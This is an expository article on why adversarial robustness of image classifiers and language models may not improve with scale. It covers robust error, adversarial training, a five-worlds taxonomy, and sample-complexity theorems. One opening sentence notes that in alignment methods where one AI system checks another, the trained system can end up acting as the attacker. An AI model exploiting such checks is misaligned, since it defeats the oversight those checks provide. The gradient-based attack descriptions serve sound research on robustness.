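# Theoretical reasons robustness might not emerge from scale

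## Why one might expect scale to bring robustness, and how it could fail to

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct outputs even on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which assign pictures to a fixed set of categories, and more recently in language models. The usual way to improve these models is to scale up their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training data, training compute, or inference compute (the computation spent on each answer after training ends). Scaling has made them far more accurate on ordinary inputs, but several theorems give reasons to doubt that it will also make them hard to fool. Robustness matters for security, and also for alignment methods in which one AI system trains or checks another, because the system being trained can end up acting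 as the attacker.

### Adversarial examples and robust error

An adversarial example is an input that an adversary picks to make a model err, often an ordinary input with a slight change. Spam filters were attacked this way earlier, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep image networks have the same weakness. In the best-known illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a classifier labels a panda a gibbon after a change to the image too small to notice.

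*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows the mechanism in a simpler case, a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the total. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction pushed the total towards the wrong answer raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read such digits easily. The error rate rose because the small shifts add up. With $n$ pixels, weights of average size $m$ and a shift of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

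To state this generally, let $X$ be an input drawn from a distribution $D$, let $f(X)$ be its correct label, and let $h$ be the classifier. The standard error is the probability that $h(X) \neq f(X)$. Robust error requires one more ingredient, a perturbation set: the changed versions of an input that the adversary may choose from. Write $B(X,\varepsilon)$ for all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $X$. Then

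$$\text{robust error} = \Pr_{X \sim D}\big[\text{there is a } Y \in B(X,\varepsilon) \text{ with } h(Y) \neq f(Y)\big].$$

$X$ counts as a failure if the classifier misclassifies even one $Y$ in its perturbation set. Since $X$ belongs to its own perturbation set, robust error can never be lower than standard error. Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding errors. For images, the usual set allows each pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. For language models, a common choice allows the attacker to append a fixed number of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the prompt.

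### Training against an adversary

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make a loss $L$, a numerical penalty for wrong answers, small on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversary inside that objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

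Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes $\delta$ to an input $x$ with label $y$. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. Adversarial training alternates between the two. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method starts from a random point in the set, takes small steps that raise the loss, and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set.

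If the loss is close to zero even for the worst change in $S$, the set of allowed changes, then no change in $S$ fools the model. Changes outside $S$ may still fool it, and in practice the search may miss the worst change in $S$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the best network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

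### The case for scale

The same experiments gave an early reason to expect larger networks to be more robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the strong attack, the networks gave the same answer for every input, even though the same networks classified images accurately after ordinary training. With larger networks, the loss on attacked images fell. This makes geometric sense, because a boundary that keeps whole neighbourhoods of points on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the points, and a larger network can represent a more complicated boundary.

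Scale might also bring robustness by changing which features models learn. A classifier that recognized pandas by their shape and colouring, as people do, would have no reason to change its answer after an invisible change to the pixels. If such features also generalize best, larger models trained on more data should come to rely on them and become robust as a by-product. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that deep networks, unlike shallow linear models, can at least represent functions that resist small perturbations, but that ordinary training does not require them to learn such functions.

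Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, observed that some problems had resisted more than a decade of research and then been solved with little more than extra compute and data. Adversarial examples, which by Gleave's count remain unsolved after some 10,000 papers, could be another such problem. Some theory also supports this expectation. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In its synthetic setting, extra capacity reduced adversarial risk more than regularization, data augmentation or adversarial training did for a comparable loss in ordinary performance. Its test on a real language model, BERT, is weaker evidence because the simulated attacks altered the model's internal representations instead of the text.

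### Average case and worst case

One reason scale might not bring robustness is that training and most benchmarks measure average error over inputs, whereas robust error depends on the worst member of each perturbation set. Suppose each input has 100 allowed variants and a model misclassifies each variant independently with probability 1%. Its average error is 1%, yet about 63% of inputs have at least one variant that it misclassifies. Cutting the average error tenfold lowers that share to about 10%, but giving the adversary 10,000 variants per input at this lower error rate raises it to nearly 100%. Real errors are not independent and real perturbation sets are vastly larger, so the specific numbers mean little, but the example shows that a model can have very low average error and still be wrong on the worst variant of almost every input.

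Szegedy and colleagues found that targeted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. The harmful inputs occupy small regions that random sampling rarely reaches. A training set is also a random sample, so adding more of the same data may lower the average error for a long time without reaching those regions.

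An early test at scale gave a similar result. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, examined image classifiers that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Standard accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark rose from 79.3% for a comparable model without the extra pictures to 85.4% for the largest new one. Resistance to blur, snow, noise and other common corruptions improved even more. At first the models also seemed to have gained adversarial robustness, since a 10-step attack that reduced the older model's accuracy to 0% left the new ones at 30% to 41%. But when Orhan ran the attack for 50 steps, none of them kept more than 0.3%. A network that other researchers had trained adversarially still had 47.9% accuracy under attack, though its standard accuracy was only 65.3%. Training on the extra pictures had made adversarial inputs somewhat harder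 to find but had not eliminated them.

Averages can hide failures even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave leading models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistent across repeated tries and close variants of a question to succeed. An adversary who searches for failures should find more than repeated tries would reveal.

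### Five possible worlds

If accurate models remain easy to fool, the cause could be the task, the data, the computation or the training method, and scale would help with only some of these. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive explanations, and a follow-up paper added a fifth. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, arranged these explanations as five worlds. In this scheme, "efficient" means that running time grows at most polynomially with input size.

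1. No robust classifier exists. More data, parameters or compute change nothing, because there is nothing to find. Only a different task would help, such as one with a smaller perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues mention a plain instance: an adversary who may move every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Other researchers have used high-dimensional geometry to construct less obvious cases.

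2. Robust classifiers exist, but none of them runs efficiently. More data does not help. More parameters and more inference compute help only at a price that soon becomes absurd as inputs grow. Degwekar and colleagues proved that such tasks exist.

3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes far more data than learning an accurate one. This is the world in which collecting data works. Extra parameters and training compute help to the extent that they let a model learn more from each example. There are simple statistical models that provably behave this way, though Bubeck and colleagues showed that under standard assumptions the extra data required is limited.

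4. An efficient robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples determines it, but no efficient training algorithm can find it. Additional data goes to waste, since no feasible procedure can exploit it. A larger network may have room for the robust solution without training ever arriving there, and the training compute for a brute-force search grows out of reach. Cryptographic assumptions imply that tasks like this exist.

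5. Robust classifiers are efficient to run and efficient to learn, and researchers have yet to find the right algorithm. What scale does here depends on which algorithm developers scale up. Ordinary training may keep producing accurate, fragile models at any size, while a better method might succeed with the data and hardware already at hand.

Where a task falls in this list depends on both its subject and its perturbation set. For example, recognizing animals could belong to world 5 if the adversary may only make invisible changes to pixels, but to world 1 if the adversary may repaint the picture.

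For ordinary photographs, human vision is evidence against the bleakest cases. Bubeck and colleagues noted that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate, which counts against world 1, and that they recognize things quickly, which counts against world 2. However, nobody can run a gradient-based attack on a human brain, so people may have adversarial examples that no one knows how to find. Human vision also doesn't show how much data or computation it would take to learn an equally robust classifier from scratch, which is the issue in worlds 3 and 4.

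Degwekar and colleagues also warn that the scheme is coarse. A polynomial running time can be far too long for any real computer, so a task could belong to world 5 and still be infeasible in practice. Their standard of success is also a fixed high accuracy, which doesn't account for how accuracy might improve as the budget grows.

### Comparing slopes

Researchers cannot directly determine by experiment which world a practical task belongs to, but they can measure how quickly robustness improves with scale and whether it keeps pace with capability. Suppose that as scale $N$ grows, standard error falls in proportion to $N^{-a}$ and robust error in proportion to $N^{-b}$. The ratio of robust to standard error then changes as $N^{a-b}$, so it grows if $a > b$ and shrinks if $a < b$. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A model starts with 5% standard error and 50% robust error,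 a ratio of 10, and a tenfold increase in scale halves its standard error.

| Robustness improves | Standard error after scaling | Robust error after scaling | Ratio | If the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more slowly than capability ($b<a$) | 2.5% | 40% | 16 | The gap widens: models become more dependable in ordinary use and relatively easier to break |
| as fast ($b=a$) | 2.5% | 25% | 10 | The gap persists in proportion, though both kinds of failure become rarer |
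| faster ($b>a$) | 2.5% | 12.5% | 5 | The gap closes, until robust error meets standard error and can fall no faster |

The apparent trend depends on the measure. In the table's top row, the difference between the two errors shrinks from 45 percentage points to 37.5, which looks encouraging, but their ratio rises. A weak attack also makes a model look more robust than it is, as it did in Orhan's 10-step results, because any attack gives only a lower bound on robust error.

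A weak model gets many inputs wrong even without an attack, which can also distort the comparison. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) therefore counted only inputs that the model had handled correctly before the attack. Their attack success rate is the share of those inputs on which the attack makes the model fail.

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute a defender uses for adversarial training with the compute an attacker then needs to reach a fixed success rate. When attacker compute is plotted against defender compute on logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 means that a defender who doubles their compute forces the attacker to do the same. With a slope below 1, the attacker gains whenever both sides double their compute.

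These measures can give different results for the same models. In *RedPhys* (2026), a set of attacks on models that reason about the physical world, larger versions of Qwen3.5 gained standard accuracy without necessarily becoming much less vulnerable. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also measured how much compute attacks required. Breaching larger models took 20 times as much compute with one attack method and 2.8 times as much with another, which looks like progress for the defender, but the attack success rate stayed similar across model sizes.

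## How much extra data robustness needs in a simple statistical model

If accurate models are fragile because they were trained on too few examples, more data should make them robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how much more is needed for an artificial task simple enough to analyse by hand. One training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier for this task, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension, whatever the learning algorithm.

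### Two Gaussian clouds

The task has two equally likely classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input $x$ has $d$ coordinates, which one can think of as pixels. The positive class centres on a hidden vector $\theta^*$ and the negative class on $-\theta^*$, and every coordinate carries independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

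The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise is much larger, with $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ for some constant $c$. For a 32×32 colour image, $d$ is 3,072 and $d^{1/4}$ is about 7.4. A single coordinate is therefore weak evidence of the class, and a classifier has to combine thousands of them.

The adversary may shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ (a max-norm perturbation). Since the class signal in a typical coordinate is about 1, $\varepsilon$ is roughly the fraction of that signal the adversary can cancel. $\varepsilon$ does not translate directly into pixel brightness.

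Schmidt and colleagues analysed a very plain learner, which multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

Multiplying by the label moves the negative examples to the positive side, so $w$ estimates $\theta^*$ with noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. The learner classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of the weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$.

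### Why one example is enough for accuracy

The classifier is right when the score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive. The score averages about $\|\theta^*\|^2 = d$ and fluctuates randomly by about $\sigma\|w\|$. After a single training example, $w$ is mostly noise and has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the fluctuation is about $\sigma^2\sqrt d = c^2 d$. The average and the fluctuation both grow in proportion to $d$, so their ratio stays at about $1/c^2$ however large $d$ is. With $c = 1/2$, the average is roughly four times the fluctuation, and the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 inputs wrong. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for small enough $c$, one example gives a standard classification error of at most 1% with high probability.

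### What the adversary can subtract

The adversary's best attack is the one that fooled the classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, a shift of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate in whichever direction lowers the score. In total it subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give the resulting robust error in closed form:

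$$\text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta^*\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the standard error.

After one example, the typical absolute weight is about $0.8\sigma$, so the adversary can subtract about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d$. This amount grows as $d^{5/4}$, while the signal grows only as $d$. For $d = 3{,}072$, $c = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, with every coordinate of $\theta^*$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, the signal is 3,072 and the adversary subtracts about 4,700. The classifier then fails on about 98% of attacked inputs, even though it almost never errs on ordinary ones.

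More examples help by shrinking the noise in the weights. With $n$ examples, and as long as that noise still dominates, the adversary subtracts about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$, and the signal stays at $d$. The signal wins when

$$d > \frac{0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 = 0.64\,c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

The $\sqrt d$ comes from errors in the learned weights. On ordinary inputs, these errors are multiplied by random noise in the new example, and most of the products cancel. The adversary aligns the perturbation with the errors, making the products add up, so the learner needs more examples to average the errors away. If $\varepsilon$ is below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, the adversary can't exploit the errors enough to matter, and one example suffices for robustness too.

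### A lower bound for every learner

Schmidt and colleagues proved a bound that applies to any way of turning a training set into a classifier, including neural networks of any size with unlimited computation. This ruled out the possibility that the extra data was needed only because averaging is a poor method. To prove the bound, they drew each coordinate of $\theta^*$ independently from a standard Gaussian and asked how much anyone could know about $\theta^*$ after $n$ examples.

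After $n$ training examples, the learner's candidates for the true mean form a Gaussian distribution around a best guess $m$. When $n$ is small, the coordinates of $m$ have a typical size of $\sqrt n/\sigma$. As far as the learner can tell, a new positive example comes from a Gaussian centred on $m$, and a new negative one from an equally wide Gaussian centred on $-m$. If no coordinate of $m$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $m$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both distributions are then identical and centred on zero, so no classifier does better than chance.

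The largest of $d$ Gaussian coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times the typical size, so this attack works as long as $n$ is below roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$. With a more cautious constant, the theorem puts the expected robust error at $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$ or more whenever

$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}, \qquad\text{which is of order}\qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}.$$

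Averaging is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible method. Training data is the only kind of scale that helps here, because the bound holds even for a learner with unlimited parameters and compute. The adversary doesn't need to know the classifier, because one fixed shift per class, computed from the training set, defeats every learner trained on that set.

### How large the gap is

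The table compares two common image sizes, with $c = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$ as before. Its last two rows follow from the closed-form error of the averaging classifier.

| | 32 × 32 colour image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension $d$ | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| $\sqrt d$ | 55 | 388 |
| Examples for 1% standard error | 1 | 1 |
| Examples for 1% robust error | about 7 | about 26 |

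The gap is real but much smaller than $\sqrt d$ suggests, because $c^2$ and $\varepsilon^2$ multiply the square root. The constants in the general theorems are too loose to estimate it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples suffice when $c \le 1/32$ and $\varepsilon$ lies between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, but averaging needs far fewer at these image sizes. Their simplified lower bound is less than one example in both columns, so it rules out no sample size there. The right constant for the best possible learner is unknown, and the theorems mainly show how the required number of examples grows.

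The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of coordinates, doubling when that number quadruples. A developer could in principle meet that need by collecting more examples, which would be infeasible if it grew exponentially.

The multiplier also shrinks for tasks that are already hard without an adversary. Carmon and colleagues raised the noise to $(n_0 d)^{1/4}$, so that even a standard error of one third takes about $n_0$ examples. Robust learning then takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many. For the larger images in the table, the square root falls from 388 at $n_0 = 1$ to 12 at $n_0 = 1{,}000$, and the gap disappears well before $n_0$ reaches $d$. On CIFAR-10, a decent classifier needs thousands of training images and an image has 3,072 coordinates, so the formula predicts hardly any gap. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues nevertheless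 lost almost half its accuracy under attack, so something the model leaves out must contribute to the difference.

Even in a simple model, whether more data can produce robustness can depend on the training objective. In the two-cloud task, all coordinates are equally noisy and the same weights, those of $\theta^*$, are best for both accuracy and robustness, so ordinary learning eventually reaches them. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) lets the noise differ between coordinates and studies simplified transformers that learn each new task from examples in the prompt. To come within the same small margin of the lowest achievable error, standard prediction needs one example in the prompt, while robust prediction again needs on the order of $\sqrt d$, here against an adversary that can move the input only a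 limited Euclidean distance. But when the informative coordinates have at least two different noise levels, a transformer with ordinary pretraining never reaches the best robust error, even with unlimited tasks and examples. It puts heavy weight on coordinates that carry little signal but also little noise, and small shifts in those coordinates can change its answer. Adversarial pretraining removes this obstacle.

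### When the right model class removes the cost

Schmidt and colleagues also built a task in which the amount of extra data robustness needs depends on the kind of classifier. In this Bernoulli model, every coordinate of an input is either $+1$ or $-1$, like a pixel that is fully white or fully black. The two classes again have templates $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, and each coordinate independently matches its class's template with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$. The bias $\tau$ is a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. If that constant is 1 and $d$ is 3,072, a coordinate matches 63% of the time. When the constant is large enough, one training example is sufficient for 1% standard error, as in the Gaussian model.

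Linear classifiers are again vulnerable, because even the perfect weights $\theta^*$ give an average score of only $2\tau d$, from which the adversary can subtract $\varepsilon d$. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, regardless of how much data it was trained on. For smaller $\varepsilon$, a linear learner with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$ examples does little better than guessing. At the largest perturbations a linear classifier can withstand, where $\varepsilon$ is close to $\tau$, this threshold is again about $\sqrt d/\log d$.

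Thresholding the input before applying the linear classifier removes the need for extra data. This step replaces each coordinate with $+1$ if it is zero or more and with $-1$ otherwise. An adversary limited to $\varepsilon < 1$ can't move a coordinate from $+1$ to below zero or from $-1$ up to zero, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has at most 1% robust error for every $\varepsilon$ below 1. Thresholding can't remove the need for extra data in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there also covers nonlinear classifiers.

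The two tasks are equally easy to learn without an adversary, so standard accuracy doesn't indicate how much data robustness will need. The Bernoulli model also shows that knowledge built into an architecture can replace data. Schmidt and colleagues found some support for this in practice. A fixed thresholding layer reduced the data needed for robustness on nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but not noticeably on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. A developer who scaled up a linear model in the Bernoulli task would need data that a better model doesn't, and beyond $3\tau$ the extra data wouldn't help.

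### Paying with unlabeled data

When robustness needs more examples, most of the extra ones can be unlabeled. Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset because people have to supply them. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) split the robust loss into a part for wrong answers on ordinary inputs and a part for answers that change under perturbation. Only the first part requires labels, because a developer can check whether an answer is stable using just the input and the model's own answer to it.

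For the two-cloud task, Carmon and colleagues proved that an old method, self-training, is enough. The learner computes $w$ from a small labeled set, uses it to guess labels for a large unlabeled set, and averages again using the guessed labels. Each wrong guess cancels a right one, which shortens the component of the new average along $\theta^*$ but leaves it pointing the right way, while the noise averages out as before. Given the $n_0$ labeled examples needed for passable standard accuracy, self-training needs about the same order of unlabeled examples as fully supervised learning needs labeled ones. The constant in the proof is 288 instead of 4, so the guarantee is much weaker in practice than "same order" suggests. Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result from a single labeled example and about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabeled ones, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just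 Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also uses only one label in the same model.

The total number of inputs needed doesn't go down, and the inputs have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues considered an unlabeled set in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs belongs to the task and the rest is noise. The number of relevant inputs needed then grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the whole set has to grow by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. If only one in ten scraped pictures is relevant, the developer needs a hundred times as many pictures as with a clean collection.

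The central prediction held for photographs of house numbers. Carmon and colleagues trained a network adversarially on 73,000 labeled pictures and measured 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding 531,000 pictures without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and restoring the labels added only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, they used self-training with 500,000 extra pictures but no adversarial training, and the network reached 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% under attack. An adversarially trained network with the same extra pictures reached 62.5% under attack. The CIFAR-10 result is closer to Kumano's setting than to the original two-cloud task, where ordinary averaging over enough data is sufficient for robustness.

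### When the classes are well separated

In the two-cloud task the classes overlap slightly, since Gaussian noise has no outer limit, but many real categories seem to have a clear gap between them. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) found that whether robustness needs little extra data in such cases depends on how wide the gap is compared with how far the adversary can move an input. They studied tasks in which some linear classifier makes no errors even when the adversary moves each input by a distance $r$.

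If the gap between the classes is only just wide enough for a robust boundary, robustness can require even more data than in the Gaussian model. A standard method that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes has an expected standard error of order $1/n$, provided that the data's overall spread is a fixed multiple of the gap. But for every learning algorithm, there is some task of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least of order $d/n$. Ignoring constants, 1% error on inputs with $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates would take about 100 examples in the standard case and about 300,000 in the robust one. The robust case needs more examples because the boundary has almost no room to move, rather than being free to lie anywhere in the gap, and the learner can locate it only from examples that happen to fall near the edge of their class.

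With some spare margin, the error bound no longer depends explicitly on the dimension. If a linear classifier could withstand shifts of $r + \gamma$ and the adversary can manage only $r$, a suitable algorithm has a robust error of order $\Delta^2/(\gamma^2 n)$, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the input space. Doubling the spare margin $\gamma$ cuts the data requirement to a quarter, so for such a task a modest reduction in the adversary's reach may help more than a large new dataset. These guarantees are for linear classifiers and kernel methods, which extend them. Photographs of cats and dogs may be far apart in pixel space even if no flat boundary separates them.

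### What carries over to real images and text

These results don't prove that image classifiers are fragile because they lack data. The Gaussian lower bound averages over random positions of $\theta^*$, so it applies to a learner that starts with no knowledge of where the classes lie. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real image data may be less noisy than their model assumes, and that a good algorithm might work for the kinds of $\theta^*$ that occur in practice while failing for most others. Network architectures already include some prior knowledge about images, such as the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture.

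The dimension of a real image is also hard to define. Replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones quadruples the number of coordinates and doubles $\sqrt d$, but the task stays exactly as hard because the copies carry no new noise. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly identical, so 150,528 overstates the dimension that matters, by an unknown amount. It may make more sense to apply the model to the features inside a trained network than to raw pixels. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this and proves robustness guarantees that weaken gradually as the features depart from a Gaussian mixture. The guarantees also depend on how strongly the network amplifies small changes to its input, which the two-cloud task leaves out. Toy distributions are common in this field.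 *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on training data and robustness, found that most of their formal results rested on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions.

Attacks on text fit these models even less well. The adversary in these models changes every coordinate slightly, whereas an attacker who appends tokens to a prompt changes a few positions completely and leaves the rest alone. Thresholding protects the Bernoulli classifier only because the adversary's changes are too small to flip any coordinate, but replacing a word does flip one.

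The gap is this large because ordinary accuracy takes so little data in these particular tasks. Without assumptions about the distribution, ordinary learning already needs a lot of data in the worst case, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robustness then raises the worst-case data requirement by at most a constant factor.

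## How much data robustness needs when nothing is assumed about the distribution

That worst-case guarantee, which holds for any data distribution, dates only from 2026. Before then, the best general bound for robust learning was exponentially worse than the one for ordinary learning. Two papers closed this gap, but only for a learner that combines many robustly trained classifiers.

### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

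Leslie Valiant introduced the usual framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. A learner receives $n$ independent examples from an unknown distribution. With high probability, it must find a classifier whose error is at most $\eta$ higher than that of the best classifier in a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers or all networks with a given architecture. The same sample size must work for every distribution.

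That sample size depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that call a number positive if it lies above some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can never label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Linear classifiers on inputs with $d$ coordinates have VC dimension $d+1$.

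For a class of VC dimension $v$, ordinary learning requires on the order of $v/\eta$ examples if some classifier in the class is perfect, and $v/\eta^2$ if none is. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reviews the classical results, in which the upper and lower bounds both grow linearly with $v$. The simple method of choosing the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors comes close to these rates.

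The robust counterpart of this method, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), chooses the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. It is the idealized form of adversarial training, in which both the attack and the search for the best classifier are perfect.

### A simple class that defeats robust training

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that RERM cannot learn robustly, however much data it gets. They start with $m$ inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The correct label is always positive. For every subset of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that labels a single point negative in the perturbation set of each input in the subset, and labels everything else positive. No two classifiers label the same point negative.

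This class has VC dimension 1 because no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels. Two private points of the same classifier always get the same label, private points of different classifiers are never both negative, and every other point is always positive. But for each subset of the $m$ inputs, some classifier is vulnerable on exactly that subset, so robust errors can form any pattern on those inputs. A low VC dimension therefore doesn't ensure that robust error on the training set is close to robust error on new inputs.

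Montasser and colleagues made learning fail by using $3m$ inputs and keeping only the classifiers that are vulnerable on exactly $m$ of them. The data come from $2m$ of the inputs, and the learner doesn't know which. One classifier is vulnerable only on the $m$ inputs that never occur, so its robust error is zero. After $m$ examples, the learner can choose a classifier that isn't vulnerable on any input it has seen, but it has to guess which of the others occur. On average, at least half of the chosen classifier's $m$ vulnerable inputs do occur, which gives a robust error of at least one quarter. They then combined such classes for every $m$ into a single class for which no sample size is enough.

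By the same argument, every proper learner, which must output a member of the class, fails. An improper learner, which may output something else, can easily succeed here by outputting a majority vote of any three different classifiers built on the $3m$ inputs. At most one of these classifiers labels any given point negative, so the vote is always right.

RERM fails this completely only when perturbation sets are infinite, but digital inputs have finitely many variants. If each input has at most $k$ allowed variants, one run of RERM needs at most about $v\log k/\eta$ examples, up to further logarithmic factors, and for some classes no proper learner can avoid the factor of $\log k$. This factor is about 216 for an attacker who appends 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and about 8,700 for one who can shift each of a small colour image's 3,072 values by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.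 A proper learner could therefore still succeed in these settings, but the guarantee would require hundreds or thousands of times more data.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner works for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. Their learner runs RERM on many small groups of training examples and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which keeps adding classifiers that do well where the earlier ones failed. It stops when the majority vote is right on every perturbation of every training example. A small number of training examples is enough to reconstruct the final vote, which limits how much it can overfit.

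The data requirement they could prove for this learner was on the order of $v\,v^*/\eta$, ignoring logarithms. Here $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, a second measure of complexity that can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$. For $v=10$, the product $v\,v^*$ can reach 20,470, whereas the ordinary requirement depends only on $v$. Whether robust learning needed that much data remained open for seven years.

### A vote that needs no extra data

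*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) answered the question with a much simpler learner. It uses bagging, an old technique that trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. For each resample, the learner picks a random number $m$, at least a quarter of the size of the training set, and draws $m$ examples with replacement from the first $m$. It then runs RERM on each resample to produce the classifiers that vote. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the vote's robust error is of order $v/n$, the same as in ordinary learning.

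The vote helps because an adversary must find a single perturbation that fools half of the classifiers, instead of one tailored to a particular classifier. Montasser proved that the largest share of classifiers any one perturbation can fool falls roughly in proportion to $v/n$, on average over inputs. This holds even for classes where each classifier's own robust error never approaches zero.

Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri reached the same rate independently in September 2026. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, they keep each training example with probability one half, run RERM on what remains, and let the classifiers from all possible subsets vote. They also obtained the best possible rate when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a case in which Montasser's bound is worse by logarithmic factors. If $R^*$ is the lowest robust error in the class,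 their learner satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{robust error} \le R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for a universal constant $C$. When $R^*=0$, only the last term remains, and halving it takes twice as much data. When $R^*$ is large, the square root dominates, and halving the excess error takes four times as much.

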